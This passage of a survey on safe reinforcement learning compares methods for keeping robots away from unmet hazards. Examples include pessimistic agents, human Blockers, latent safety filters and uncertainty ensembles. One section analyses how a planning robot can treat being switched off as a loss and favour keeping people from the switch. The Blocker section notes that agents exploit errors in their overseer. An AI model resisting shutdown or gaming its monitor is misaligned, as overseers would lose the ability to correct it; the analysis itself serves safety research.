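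The agent has a large collection of possible models of the world and gives each one a probability, which it updates as evidence comes in. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then picks the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. It too has a mentor, and lets the mentor choose when the mentor might do much better or when every policy's worst expected reward is zero.

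This helps the agent avoid an event E that has never happened, such as a vase breaking. Along with the true model, the collection contains a copy that is identical until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Both models predict the same observations before E, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same until E happens. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan whose next action causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

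Let w be the initial probability of the true model and c the fixed ratio of the copy's probability to it. The probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause E is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, β has to be 0.999999 for this to reach 90 per cent. Watching the mentor first would raise w and so make the requirement easier to meet.

The designers need only assume that some program, within limits on its running time and memory, could detect E. They don't have to describe E or know that it is bad, so the method can cover a harm that nobody thought of. The collection may also include models with mechanics the agent has never seen.

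The drawback is that the agent treats harmless unprecedented events the same way. It would be as reluctant to open a cupboard for the first time as to break the vase, at least until the mentor had opened it. The protection also ends once an event has happened, so if the mentor breaks one vase, the theorem no longer covers the event "a vase breaks".

Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this caution, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost never has to call for help. In one of their examples, it does better than a mentor who flips a coin to choose between a good action and a mediocre one. But they have no bound on how long the agent takes to reach this point, and the calculation is intractable unless the collection of models is very simple. Cruder forms of pessimism have worked poorly. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which learning from the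 worst possible return did more harm than good, and Thomas and colleagues had to stop using the worst case over their ensemble because the agent would not explore.

### Predicting the fall and stepping forward

The more practical sources of knowledge usually fill only one gap. If the −100 is missing at the ledge, even a planner with a perfect model of the floor values the forward step at

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

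and takes it. Even with a slip rate of 90 per cent, the step would be worth 0.2, which is still more than turning back. To avoid the drop, the robot needs to know both that it may fall and that falling is bad.

### Writing down what counts as failure

The designers can supply the second part themselves. They can define a failure set (the states that count as failures) with a test like the one Thomas and colleagues used, or write a cost function, which can penalize a scratch less than a fall.

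Knowledge of an unmet danger works best when it describes outcomes. A rule such as "the robot's body has dropped more than 20 centimetres within a second" covers ledges, staircases and open manholes, including ones the designers never saw. A planner can use its model to predict which actions would break the rule. If the model is a latent world model, it needs a head that recovers the body's height from the latent state.

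A model-free agent can use the rule only after a fall. The designers could instead give it a list of dangerous actions, and some of the theory that Plaut and colleagues review assumes that the agent starts with one. Writing such a list takes much more work than stating the rule, because somebody has to work out the consequences of each action in each place beforehand.

A failure set is enough to handle a new situation if the agent also has a good model. It covers a new harm only if the designers' wording happens to include that harm. It doesn't help with new mechanics, because a robot whose model contains no slips will never predict a state that triggers the rule. A broader rule catches more harms but blocks more useful behaviour. The 20-centimetre rule, for example, would keep the robot out of lifts.

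### People who block actions

A person may recognise a danger on sight even when nobody can write a test for it. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person oversaw agents learning three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, the game was slowed down and the person watched every frame. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours at full speed. They set its threshold to err towards blocking harmless actions rather than missing catastrophes.

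Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 of these events in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw the agents, none occurred in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well.

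The Blocker failed in Road Runner. Deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 but did not stop, because there were more ways to die and the agent found situations in which the Blocker made mistakes. An agent seeking reward will tend to find the errors in its overseer, much as a planner finds the errors in its model.

Saunders and colleagues also tried giving the agent a large penalty for each catastrophe without blocking it. That agent kept causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games. In Pong, this happened because of the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described, so the Blocker has to stay in place permanently. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents with a different learning algorithm, and on one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

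Any kind of learner can use a Blocker, because it sits between the agent and the environment. The person knows both what is harmful and how the environment works, and can prevent a failure that the agent has never had. But the person has to foresee it. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error can come hundreds of frames earlier. Cohen and Hutter add that a person who would never cause a certain failure by accident may still not recognise when an agent is heading towards it, so their mentor chooses actions and does not have to judge the agent's.

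After the person leaves, the Blocker can recognise only dangers that resemble those the person blocked. A danger that comes up once in 100 hours has about a 4 per cent chance of appearing during 4.5 hours of watching. A person could watch for longer, but Saunders and colleagues estimate that some other Atari games would have needed years of a person's time.

### Labels on imagined behaviour

A learned model can generate dangerous situations on purpose, so people don't have to wait for them to come up in real behaviour. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) presents a method, ReQueST, in which people judge behaviour that the agent has only simulated.

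ReQueST starts with a dynamics model trained on random behaviour or safe demonstrations. It uses the model to generate hypothetical sequences of states, and the user assigns a reward to each transition. It then trains an ensemble of networks on these labels to predict the user's reward. The agent plans with the dynamics model and the learned reward, and acts in the real environment only once the user is satisfied with the reward predictions.

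The method searches for four kinds of sequence. The first maximises disagreement among the reward networks, because labels for these sequences carry the most information. The second maximises predicted reward, which reveals cases where the networks overestimate it. The third minimises predicted reward, so that the user sees many probable disasters. The fourth maximises novelty, regardless of reward. In a car-racing game, the sequences with minimum reward showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could.

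In a simple navigation task, the agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near a trap, during the test. Methods that used real behaviour from the training setting reached the goal quickly and did not learn about the trap. ReQueST generated hypothetical states in and around the trap, obtained labels for them, and produced an agent that never crashed in the test. ReQueST also beat the earlier methods in the image-based racing game. These experiments used simulated users, so they do not show how accurately or patiently people would label such sequences.

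At the ledge, ReQueST could supply the missing reward of −100. The model would simulate the robot sliding over the edge, and the user would mark this as terrible. The fall would then be a known harm in a situation the robot has never met, which a planner can handle. A model-free learner could also use the finished reward predictor, but it would have to practise inside the model to benefit before its first real fall.

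All of this depends on whether the model can simulate the disaster. A model trained only on carpet will not show a slip, so the user cannot label one. Safe demonstrations are the obvious data for a real robot, since random actions could damage it, but they contain no failures, so the model has to extrapolate to produce one. The search can also produce sequences that are informative but unrealistic. DeepMind found that the best balance between realistic and informative sequences varied by task.

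### Staging rare events in a simulator

If designers know how a dangerous event works, they can build it into a simulator and let the agent fail there. This is the only source that suits a model-free agent as well as any other agent, because a model-free agent learns by failing and simulated failures do no damage.

Simulators are particularly useful for rare events. If an event happens once in 10,000 trips, a robot that has made 1,000 trips has a 90 per cent chance of never having met it. In a simulator, the designers can stage the event in every tenth run, so the robot will meet it about 100 times in 1,000 runs.

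The agent will then learn that the event is 1,000 times more common than it really is. In the corridors from the previous section, the robot cannot see whether there is a drop at the end. If a tenth of the simulated corridors have one, stepping forward is worth 0.1 × (−18.4) + 0.9 × 2 = −0.04, and the robot learns to turn back every time. At the true frequency, the step is worth nearly +2. Designers may be happy with the extra caution, or they can correct for it by giving each staged run a weight of 0.001 in training and slightly raising the weight of the ordinary runs. The correction is less necessary when the agent can see the danger coming, because it can learn one response for when the danger is there and another for when it isn't.

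A simulator can cover all three kinds of unmet hazard, but only hazards its designers thought of. It can even supply new mechanics, as when a programmer who knows about ice adds it to the simulator for a robot that has never been on any. A simulator learned from recordings is much less reliable, since it has the same gaps as the recordings.

Lessons from simulation may also transfer poorly when the hazard is hard to simulate. SafeDojo's robots avoided real obstacles far more often after seeing simulated collisions, but a robot arm near a household object is fairly easy to simulate. Saunders and colleagues considered it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, because people change their strategy in response to the machine. They also pointed out that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

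### Knowledge in pretrained models

Amodei and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn about tigers from a book. A pretrained language model has in effect done this, since its training text includes many descriptions of accidents and warnings about them. A vision-language model can connect some of this knowledge to camera images.

An agent can get access to this knowledge in several ways. The model can suggest entries for the designers' failure set. It can also check the images a planner predicts for damage or injuries. That check requires a world model that produces images, or at least one whose latent states the designers can decode. The model can also check proposed actions one at a time, as the Blocker does, and this works for a model-free agent too.

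Text is most likely to help an agent with harms that are new to it. A robot whose reward function does not cover vases could learn from text that people mind when a vase breaks. It could also learn general facts about how the world works, such as what water does to burning oil, and perhaps that bare floors can be slippery. Text will not contain the slip rate of the particular floor the robot is on.

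Such an adviser has to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly objects to 2 per cent of safe ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, there will be about 200 false alarms for every real danger. A task of 100 safe steps will have an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Designers will be tempted to raise the threshold for objecting, and the adviser will then miss more real dangers.

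Even if a network contains knowledge of a danger, that knowledge may not affect its behaviour. OpenVLA-OFT, the starting policy in the SafeDojo experiments, builds on pretrained vision and language models, yet it often hit the obstacle. The experiment does not show whether the policy failed to recognise the danger or recognised it but failed to steer around it.

### Being switched off as an unmet hazard

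A planner may also avoid events that its designers want it to accept. Suppose an office robot earns 1 point per step for useful work, with γ = 0.99, so that its expected discounted total if it keeps working is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Its model includes data on other machines stopping when someone presses a switch, and predicts that a robot that is off earns nothing. The planner therefore counts being switched off as a loss of 100 points, although the robot has never been switched off and nobody listed the switch as a hazard. A plan that keeps people away from the switch then scores well, for the same reason that turning back from a ledge does. The same applies to other events the agent can represent but has never experienced, such as a change to its reward function. A Q-learning table would contain no information about the switch's effect until somebody had pressed it.

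The predicted loss from being switched off comes from this particular objective, not from foresight itself. If the robot instead lost a point for every step of unfinished work, it would predict a gain from being switched off. A planner that looks only ten steps ahead, with no estimate of value beyond that, would predict a loss of at most 10 points. A robot also has little reason to resist if it expects people to notice and switch it off anyway. Resistance is therefore not inevitable, but designers cannot always choose the harmless settings. A car needs to look 40 steps ahead to brake in time, and with the office robot's objective, looking that far ahead would raise the predicted loss from being switched off to about 33 points.

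## Keeping the agent away from what its model does not know

A robot that has only walked on carpet has no data on how slippery ice is. But if it can detect that gap in its data, it can stay off the ice without knowing what would happen there. Several recent methods work this way, treating whatever the model lacks the data to predict as a possible hazard, so nobody has to foresee the particular danger. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the drawback is that the robot also avoids many harmless things.

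These methods have to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. The randomness of the world itself, called aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much data the agent collects.

### Five guesses about ice

Suppose ice covers the ledge, and the robot has never touched ice. The rewards are the same as before, but the slip rate p is unknown. Stepping forward is worth 2 − 102p, so the break-even slip rate is still about 2 per cent.

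The robot has an ensemble of five networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training makes their predictions similar where there are data, but not on ice, where there are none. If they predict slip rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the resulting values for the forward step range from +2 to −59.2. A robot that avoids any action whose predicted values differ this much will stop.

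An ordinary planner would also stop here, because the average guess of 0.26 gives the step a value of about −24.5. Avoiding disagreement helps more when the −100 penalty is missing. The step is then worth 2 − 2p, which is +0.8 even at the highest guess, so the ordinary planner steps forward. The networks still disagree about where the step leads, so a robot that avoids disagreement turns back from the drop without knowing it is harmful. This protects against a new harm only if the mechanics are unfamiliar too. All five networks would agree that a pushed vase falls, so the robot would push it.

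The networks may also agree about ice. They all learned from carpet, where the robot never slipped, so all five may predict 0. They then agree on +2, and the robot steps forward. Training on carpet doesn't determine what they predict for ice, but networks with the same design and data often generalize in the same way.

Disagreement is also different from unpredictability. If a slip counts as 1 and a safe step as 0, the variance of the outcome in the original corridor is 0.16, because every network predicts a slip rate of 0.2. On ice, the combined variance of the five guesses is only slightly higher, at 0.192. Of that, 0.146 is the average of the networks' own variances, and the remaining 0.046 comes from disagreement, which is zero in the corridor. A robot that avoided all unpredictability would treat the corridor almost like the ice and would hardly go anywhere.

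### Latent safety filters

When a robot detects that its model is out of its depth, a safety filter can choose what the robot does instead, as Kim and colleagues' filter did when it lifted the pan of wax. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced filters that work inside a latent world model, such as a recurrent state-space model. These filters are meant to prevent failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define in a formula, such as a robot arm spilling sweets from an open bag. If the arm yanks the bag upwards, a spill may be unavoidable before any sweets have left the bag.

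The filter starts with a failure classifier, which gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z). The margin is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure, and the classifier learns it from labelled observations. From these margins, the filter learns a safety value:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

The maximum means that the robot acts as safely as it can from now on, and the minimum selects the lowest margin in the rollout. Suppose the best available rollout has margins of 0.8, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.9. Adding them, as a total reward would, gives a positive number, but the safety value is −0.5 because the rollout includes a failure. Just after the arm yanks the bag, the margin is still positive but the safety value is already negative. Thomas and colleagues called such states irrecoverable, and this method learns to identify them.

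While the safety value is positive, the robot follows its normal policy. Otherwise, a safety policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest predicted safety value. Later versions check the state the proposed action would lead to, and intervene when that state's safety value is at or below a small positive threshold δ.

The filter learns from rollouts inside the world model, so it needs no demonstrations of how to recover and no failures beyond those in the recorded data. Nakamura and colleagues report that it reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations. On a real robot arm, it also worked with bag colours and backgrounds that were not in its training data. They caution that any assurance applies only to the robot's representation of the world, so the filter will allow a yank if the model wrongly predicts that it is harmless.

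### Counting ignorance as failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how such an error arises. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car vanished and reappeared somewhere safe. The region was out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, so the model predicted an outcome that resembled the training data instead. A filter trained on these predictions learns to treat driving into the region as safe.

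Their method, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of small networks that predict the next latent state. The ensemble trains separately from the world model, which is larger and harder to train in several copies. Each network outputs a mean and a variance. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, and the disagreement u is the entropy of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The subtraction removes randomness, much as the variance calculation did for the ice.

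UNISafe measures disagreement for each combination of state and action. Checking only the predicted state would miss the error, because the invented position of the car is a familiar one. The new margin is

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier predicts a failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. The filter computes its safety value from this margin, so it also avoids states from which the robot could not help drifting into unfamiliar territory. If even the safety policy's action has too much disagreement, the robot halts so that a person can step in.

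### What the threshold guarantees

The filter stops the robot during ordinary work if ε is too low and misses real danger if ε is too high. Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a limit that most new cases from the same source will not exceed.

For a task with stacked blocks, they held out 100 recorded trajectories and found, for each one, the level of disagreement that 95 per cent of its steps stayed below. They sorted these levels and used the 96th smallest as ε. For a new trajectory from the same source, the probability is at least 95 per cent that disagreement will stay within ε on at least 95 per cent of its steps.

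This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not establish how often an unfamiliar step will exceed the threshold, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar steps. Five identical networks would satisfy the guarantee but never detect an unfamiliar step, because their disagreement would always be zero.

One test with the simulated car shows how much the threshold matters. None of the 1,000 training trajectories entered the failure region, so the filter had to infer the region from disagreement alone. The table compares the calibrated threshold with thresholds 0.3 higher and 0.3 lower.

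| Threshold | Safe states classified as safe (%) | Unsafe states classified as unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 85 | 96 |
| Calibrated | 93 | 95 |
| 0.3 higher | 98 | 43 |

Lowering the threshold caught almost no additional unsafe states but blocked more safe ones. Raising it made the filter miss more than half of the unsafe states. Here, calibrating on safe data alone happened to give a threshold that was also good for detecting danger.

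### Fewer failures and more unfinished tasks

In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data contained 1,000 trajectories by an expert driver who kept well clear of it and 50 random ones, some of which hit it. A latent safety filter without the ensemble classified 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe. Both were also tested from 181 difficult starting positions, where the car was safe but facing the obstacle. UNISafe kept the car safe 82 per cent of the time, and the filter without the ensemble did so 63 per cent of the time.

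The advantage depended on how much of the danger appeared in the data. With no random trajectories, UNISafe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 84 per cent, while the plain filter's was 50 per cent, no better than chance. With 500 or more random trajectories, both scored 97 per cent. Measuring the model's uncertainty is therefore most useful for hazards that are rare in the data or missing from it.

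The car experiments also needed some help from the designers. The car could escape the obstacle by driving out of the mapped area into space that was safe but completely unfamiliar. UNISafe would have treated leaving the area as a failure, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to turn off the uncertainty penalty there. In a real building, somebody would have to know which unfamiliar places are harmless.

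In the block task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. DreamerV3 had trained the normal policy, and the filters learned from 3,000 trajectories that included successes and failures. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions. The model-free filter learned safety values directly from recorded transitions, with a penalty on actions that were missing from the data. The method in the last row measures the networks' disagreement without separating out randomness.

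| Filter | Safe success (%) | Failure (%) | Unfinished (%) | Steps overridden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Model-free | 63 | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| Latent safety filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and completed more tasks than any other method in the table, although it overrode more than a third of the policy's actions. The version in the last row had a failure rate 2 percentage points lower, which could easily be chance, but its rate of unfinished runs was 20 points higher. Even if the reduction in failures is real, that version is better only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished run.

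Caution interfered more with finishing the task when the normal policy had learned by imitating 200 safe demonstrations. UNISafe reduced that policy's failure rate from 44 to 15 per cent but raised its share of unfinished runs from 4 to 28 per cent. One possible reason is that a policy trained only on good examples has not learned how to continue from the unusual positions a filter leaves it in.

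A milder approach uses no filter and instead subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the reward during training. A policy trained this way on the block data failed in 63 per cent of runs, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26 per cent. This policy was weaker to begin with, so the comparison reflects more than uncertainty, but it does show that such a penalty may not be enough. A policy can still take an uncertain action if the expected reward outweighs the penalty, whereas the filter blocks the action.

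Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm playing Jenga, which had to remove a block from a tower without toppling it. The data contained 720 trajectories, 90 of them failures, but covered only a few of the ways a tower can fall. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, the robot failed in 82 per cent of the replays with the plain filter and 8 per cent with UNISafe. The blocks always started in nearly the same arrangement. The system can detect that a very different tower is unfamiliar and halt, but it cannot continue playing.

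Seo and colleagues note that low disagreement does not prove a prediction correct, even on familiar data. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unknown disturbs it later.

### Exploring from a safe start

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar never collects the data that would make it familiar. To learn safely, it has to explore unfamiliar situations without going too far beyond what it knows. *ACTSAFE* (Sukhija et al., 2025) describes an algorithm that seeks out uncertainty while keeping expected cost within a limit.

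ActSafe starts with at least one policy known to be safe. It keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and assigns each policy the highest expected cost that any of these models predicts. It then adds policies similar enough to a safe one to stay within the cost limit. For example, if the limit is 5 and a safe policy has a worst-case cost of 3, ActSafe can add any policy whose cost could differ from the safe policy's by at most 2. If new data reduce the worst-case cost to 1, the permitted difference grows to 4.

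ActSafe treats a policy as safe only if even its most pessimistic model predicts that the robot will stay within the safety limit. Among these policies, it first tries those whose predicted paths are most uncertain, because they provide the most information. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including early in learning. As with PPO-Lagrangian, the limit applies to an average, so individual failures can still happen. The cost function must also be known in advance, so the guarantee does not cover new harms.

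The proof assumes that small changes in the state have limited effects on what happens next, which fits poorly at the edge of a drop. It also assumes that the true dynamics lie within the model's error bars. The formula for the number of exploratory episodes contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

These results apply to an idealised version that uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that calculate their own uncertainty. A practical version works with Dreamer-style models and camera images. It violated the constraints significantly less often on standard benchmarks, including Safety Gym, according to As and colleagues. However, the theorem does not automatically carry over to neural networks.

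### Avoiding failures and uncertain regions together

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) combines a filter like UNISafe's with repeated learning. The algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, goes through the following cycle:

1. It trains an ensemble of seven networks on all the data so far.
2. It trains a filter on rollouts from this model. The filter earns 1 for each step that is both safe and certain. If the rollout enters a failure or an uncertain region, the filter receives −100 and the rollout ends.
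3. It trains a new control policy with the filter switched on, using both rollouts and 40,000 steps in the real environment.
4. It adds the real steps to its data and starts again.

New data make the model certain about a larger region, so the next filter can be less restrictive. The filter changes a proposed action only as much as needed to make it allowed. For example, suppose a policy can push a cart with any force from −1 to 1, and the filter allows only forces of at least 0.5. If the policy proposes 0.2, the cart receives 0.5. A separate penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than it needs to.

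Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks. In a version of Cart-Pole, the cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track without running off it or letting the pole tilt by more than about 24 degrees. In the other task, a two-legged walker had to move forward while keeping its height and torso angle within limits. The walker's state has 17 numbers and its action has 6, compared with 4 and 1 for the cart.

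The three comparison methods were PPO-Lagrangian; DH-RL, which learns a filter by practising in a simulator; and Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based method with no safety mechanism. Over ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of them. On Cart-Pole, it never failed more than once in a run. The other failure counts appear only on a logarithmic chart.

Of the methods that account for safety, Dyna-SAuR earned the highest reward on Cart-Pole and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna, which does not account for safety, earned more than all of them on both tasks, which gives some idea of how much reward is lost to caution here.

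These failure counts leave out the starting data. Dyna-SAuR began with 30,000 steps for Cart-Pole and 4 million for the walker, collected without safety constraints. The other methods had the same number of steps before counting began. For the walker, a partly trained controller collected the data, taking a random action at every second step, so it probably fell many times. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so 4 million steps amount to at least 8,000 episodes. Eisele and colleagues point out that logged data from another source could replace this stage. Without such data, most of the failures still happen, but before the count starts.

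The walker needs so much data because the filter allows a whole range of actions in each state, and the model has to be certain about all of them. If each number in the state and action could take 10 values, the cart would have 10⁵ combinations and the walker 10²³. The region where the cart's model was certain grew until it included the distant goal, and the cart's rewards rose as the region grew. The walker's region grew less, and its reward levelled off early. The walker did learn a way of walking that was not in the starting data, but Eisele and colleagues name the region's slow growth in high dimensions as a limitation.

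They also checked whether the model's certain predictions were accurate on Cart-Pole. In two slices of the state space, every certain prediction was close to the true next state. The model was also accurate over a much larger region where its predictions were not certain, so the filter was blocking many actions whose outcomes the model could have predicted well.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

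The dynamics stayed the same in these Cart-Pole tests, so agreement between the networks remained a good sign of accuracy. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested what happens when the dynamics change. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training.

The plain latent safety filter and UNISafe both let the car hit an obstacle. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the collision. A map of disagreement across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the zone and its surroundings. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction, like the five networks that all predict a slip rate of 0 for ice.

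A third filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold during use, but it also failed to prevent a collision. It compares the safety value with an updated estimate of the same value. Both came from the wrong world model, so they agreed while the car was moving too fast.

Cao and Bansal show only one run of the car for each filter and give no failure rate, so the experiment does not show how often this happens. It does show that disagreement can stay low when the dynamics have changed, because disagreement measures how much the networks differ from each other, not how much they differ from what the car actually does.

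### Watching for prediction errors

As a remedy, Cao and Bansal propose making that comparison. The observed prediction error is the distance between the latent state the world model predicts and the one its encoder computes from the next camera image. If the model predicts that the car will travel 5 centimetres in a step and it travels 7.5, the error can show up in the next image. In their experiment, the observed prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone.

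The filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, then finds the lowest safety value within that radius. Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4, the lowest value within the radius is 0.1, and the threshold is 0.15. The safety policy takes over because 0.1 is below the threshold, whereas a filter that checked only the predicted state would have let the robot continue. In the car experiment, this filter intervened early enough to avoid the obstacle.

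The radius adapts as the robot moves. In the experiments with a robot arm, the target was for one error in five to fall outside it. The radius is set so that a fraction 1 − αₜ of past errors fall within it, where αₜ starts at 0.2. Each error outside the radius lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the radius, and each error inside raises αₜ by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when there are four errors inside for every one outside. A maximum radius, calibrated on recorded trajectories, keeps states that make no physical sense out of the filter's calculations.

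Cao and Bansal prove a limit on the fraction of errors that fall outside the radius. With their settings for the simulated arm, the fraction over T steps is at most 0.3 + 17/T, with at least 95 per cent probability. That allows 47 per cent of errors to fall outside in a run of 100 steps, and about 32 per cent in a run of 1,000. Those errors could all come just before a collision. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which would not be true if the agent met a new slippery zone. The theorem is therefore weak support for safety, and the experiments matter more.

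In the simulated arm task, the robot had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal tested ordinary conditions, delayed camera images, and a mismatch in the length of the model's time steps. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and completed about as many tasks as the others. With the delays or the mismatch, it completed the most tasks, but UNISafe had fewer failures. This was partly because UNISafe stalled. Its ensemble's disagreement was so high that it kept flagging states as unfamiliar, and the safety policy kept taking over. In the car task, the disagreement had been too low to protect the car.

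The new filter also left more tasks unfinished when conditions changed. It moved the arm away from the vase and returned control once the safety value had recovered, but the normal policy had not been trained to continue from there. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a broken vase, because the robot can try the task again but cannot undo the damage.

They then tested a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying successful and failed attempts. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe prevented many, because the jerk was an unfamiliar action on which its networks disagreed. When the camera images were 10 steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the older filters rescued half as many failed attempts as the new filter. The search for the lowest safety value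 raised the total computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, within the 67 milliseconds available.

If its networks disagree, an ensemble can flag something unfamiliar before the robot touches it. Observed error reveals mistakes that the networks share, but only after the robot experiences one. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and do not claim that it guarantees safety.

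Because of this delay, the robot can fall off the ledge before the filter becomes cautious. Suppose the ice begins five steps before the edge, the slip rate is 0.2, and every network predicts 0. The robot has a 67 per cent chance of slipping at least once before it reaches the edge, and the resulting prediction error may make the filter cautious in time. If it doesn't slip, it reaches the edge with no sign that its model is wrong. If only the ledge itself is icy, there is no prediction error until the robot falls. The filter starts each run with its maximum radius, but after a long corridor in which the model predicted every step correctly, the radius will have shrunk by the time the robot reaches the ice.

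## Testing whether news of a danger changes behaviour at once

A robot may learn that a place has become dangerous before it goes back there. Its behaviour when it returns distinguishes model-free from model-based learning more clearly than its number of accidents, because that number also depends on how fast the robot learns and how much it explores.

Suppose the designers hang a net below the ledge. A slip then does no harm, so stepping forward is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and a Q-learning robot and a planner both learn to do it. Somebody removes the net overnight, and the next morning each robot passes under the ledge and sees bare floor. Neither has ever had a harmful fall, but the planner's reward function includes the −100 for hitting the floor.

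The planner's model now predicts that a slip at the ledge ends on the floor. The planner recalculates the value of stepping forward as −18.4 and turns back. The Q-learning robot updates an entry only after taking that action. Its entry for stepping forward is still 1.6, so it steps forward, and the entry will not drop until the robot has fallen.

This is a revaluation test, in which an outcome's value changes after training and the experimenter checks whether the agent behaves differently before it has tried the action again. Only the first choice counts, because after that both robots have fresh experience of the ledge. A Dyna robot is allowed to practise in its model between the news and the test, because that involves no real steps.

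An agent can also pass the test for the wrong reason. A Q-learning robot that had trained at the ledge both with and without the net, and could see whether the net was there, would have a separate entry for each case and would switch at once without predicting anything. The change therefore has to be new to the agent. The news might also make the robot more cautious in general. To rule that out, the experimenter can take down a net at another ledge and check that the robot still steps forward at this one.

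### Habits and goals in animals

Psychologists developed the test, called outcome devaluation, to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome or out of habit. In a typical version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then take the lever away and make the food repellent by pairing it with illness. When they return the lever, they deliver no food, so the rat cannot learn anything new from pressing. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, which is that the rat stops pressing if the action is goal-directed and continues if it is habitual.

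Researchers often model goal-directed action as model-based planning and habit as model-free learning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that recent accounts question this view of habit and attribute habits to repetition, regardless of the action's value. An animal might also keep pressing because it poorly remembers which action earns which outcome. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* describes patients with this kind of knowledge gap, and reports that five attempts to create habits in healthy people by overtraining all failed. Changing behaviour at once is therefore fairly good evidence of foresight, but failing to change is weaker evidence of reliance on stored values.

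Robinson and Berridge (2013) studied the opposite change, from bad to good. Their rats had learned to find a cue repulsive because it signalled an unpleasantly salty taste. When the rats' bodies later lacked salt, they sought out the cue straight away. A value stored from the earlier tastings would have kept them away, so their response must have depended on their present need. But salt hunger is a basic drive, and rats may have a mechanism for it that does not work for other outcomes. Approaching a cue is also simpler than choosing an action by working out where it leads.

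Inherited responses complicate much of the animal evidence on danger. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, point out that an animal facing a mortal threat can rarely risk exploring to find the best response, and that hard-wired defences make this unnecessary. An animal that avoids a predator on first sight may therefore be following a fixed rule rather than predicting harm, much like the helicopter software that gains height near the ground. Revaluation helps to tell the two apart, because a fixed rule produces the same response even when somebody has just made the threat harmless.

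### Shocks and a virtual panther

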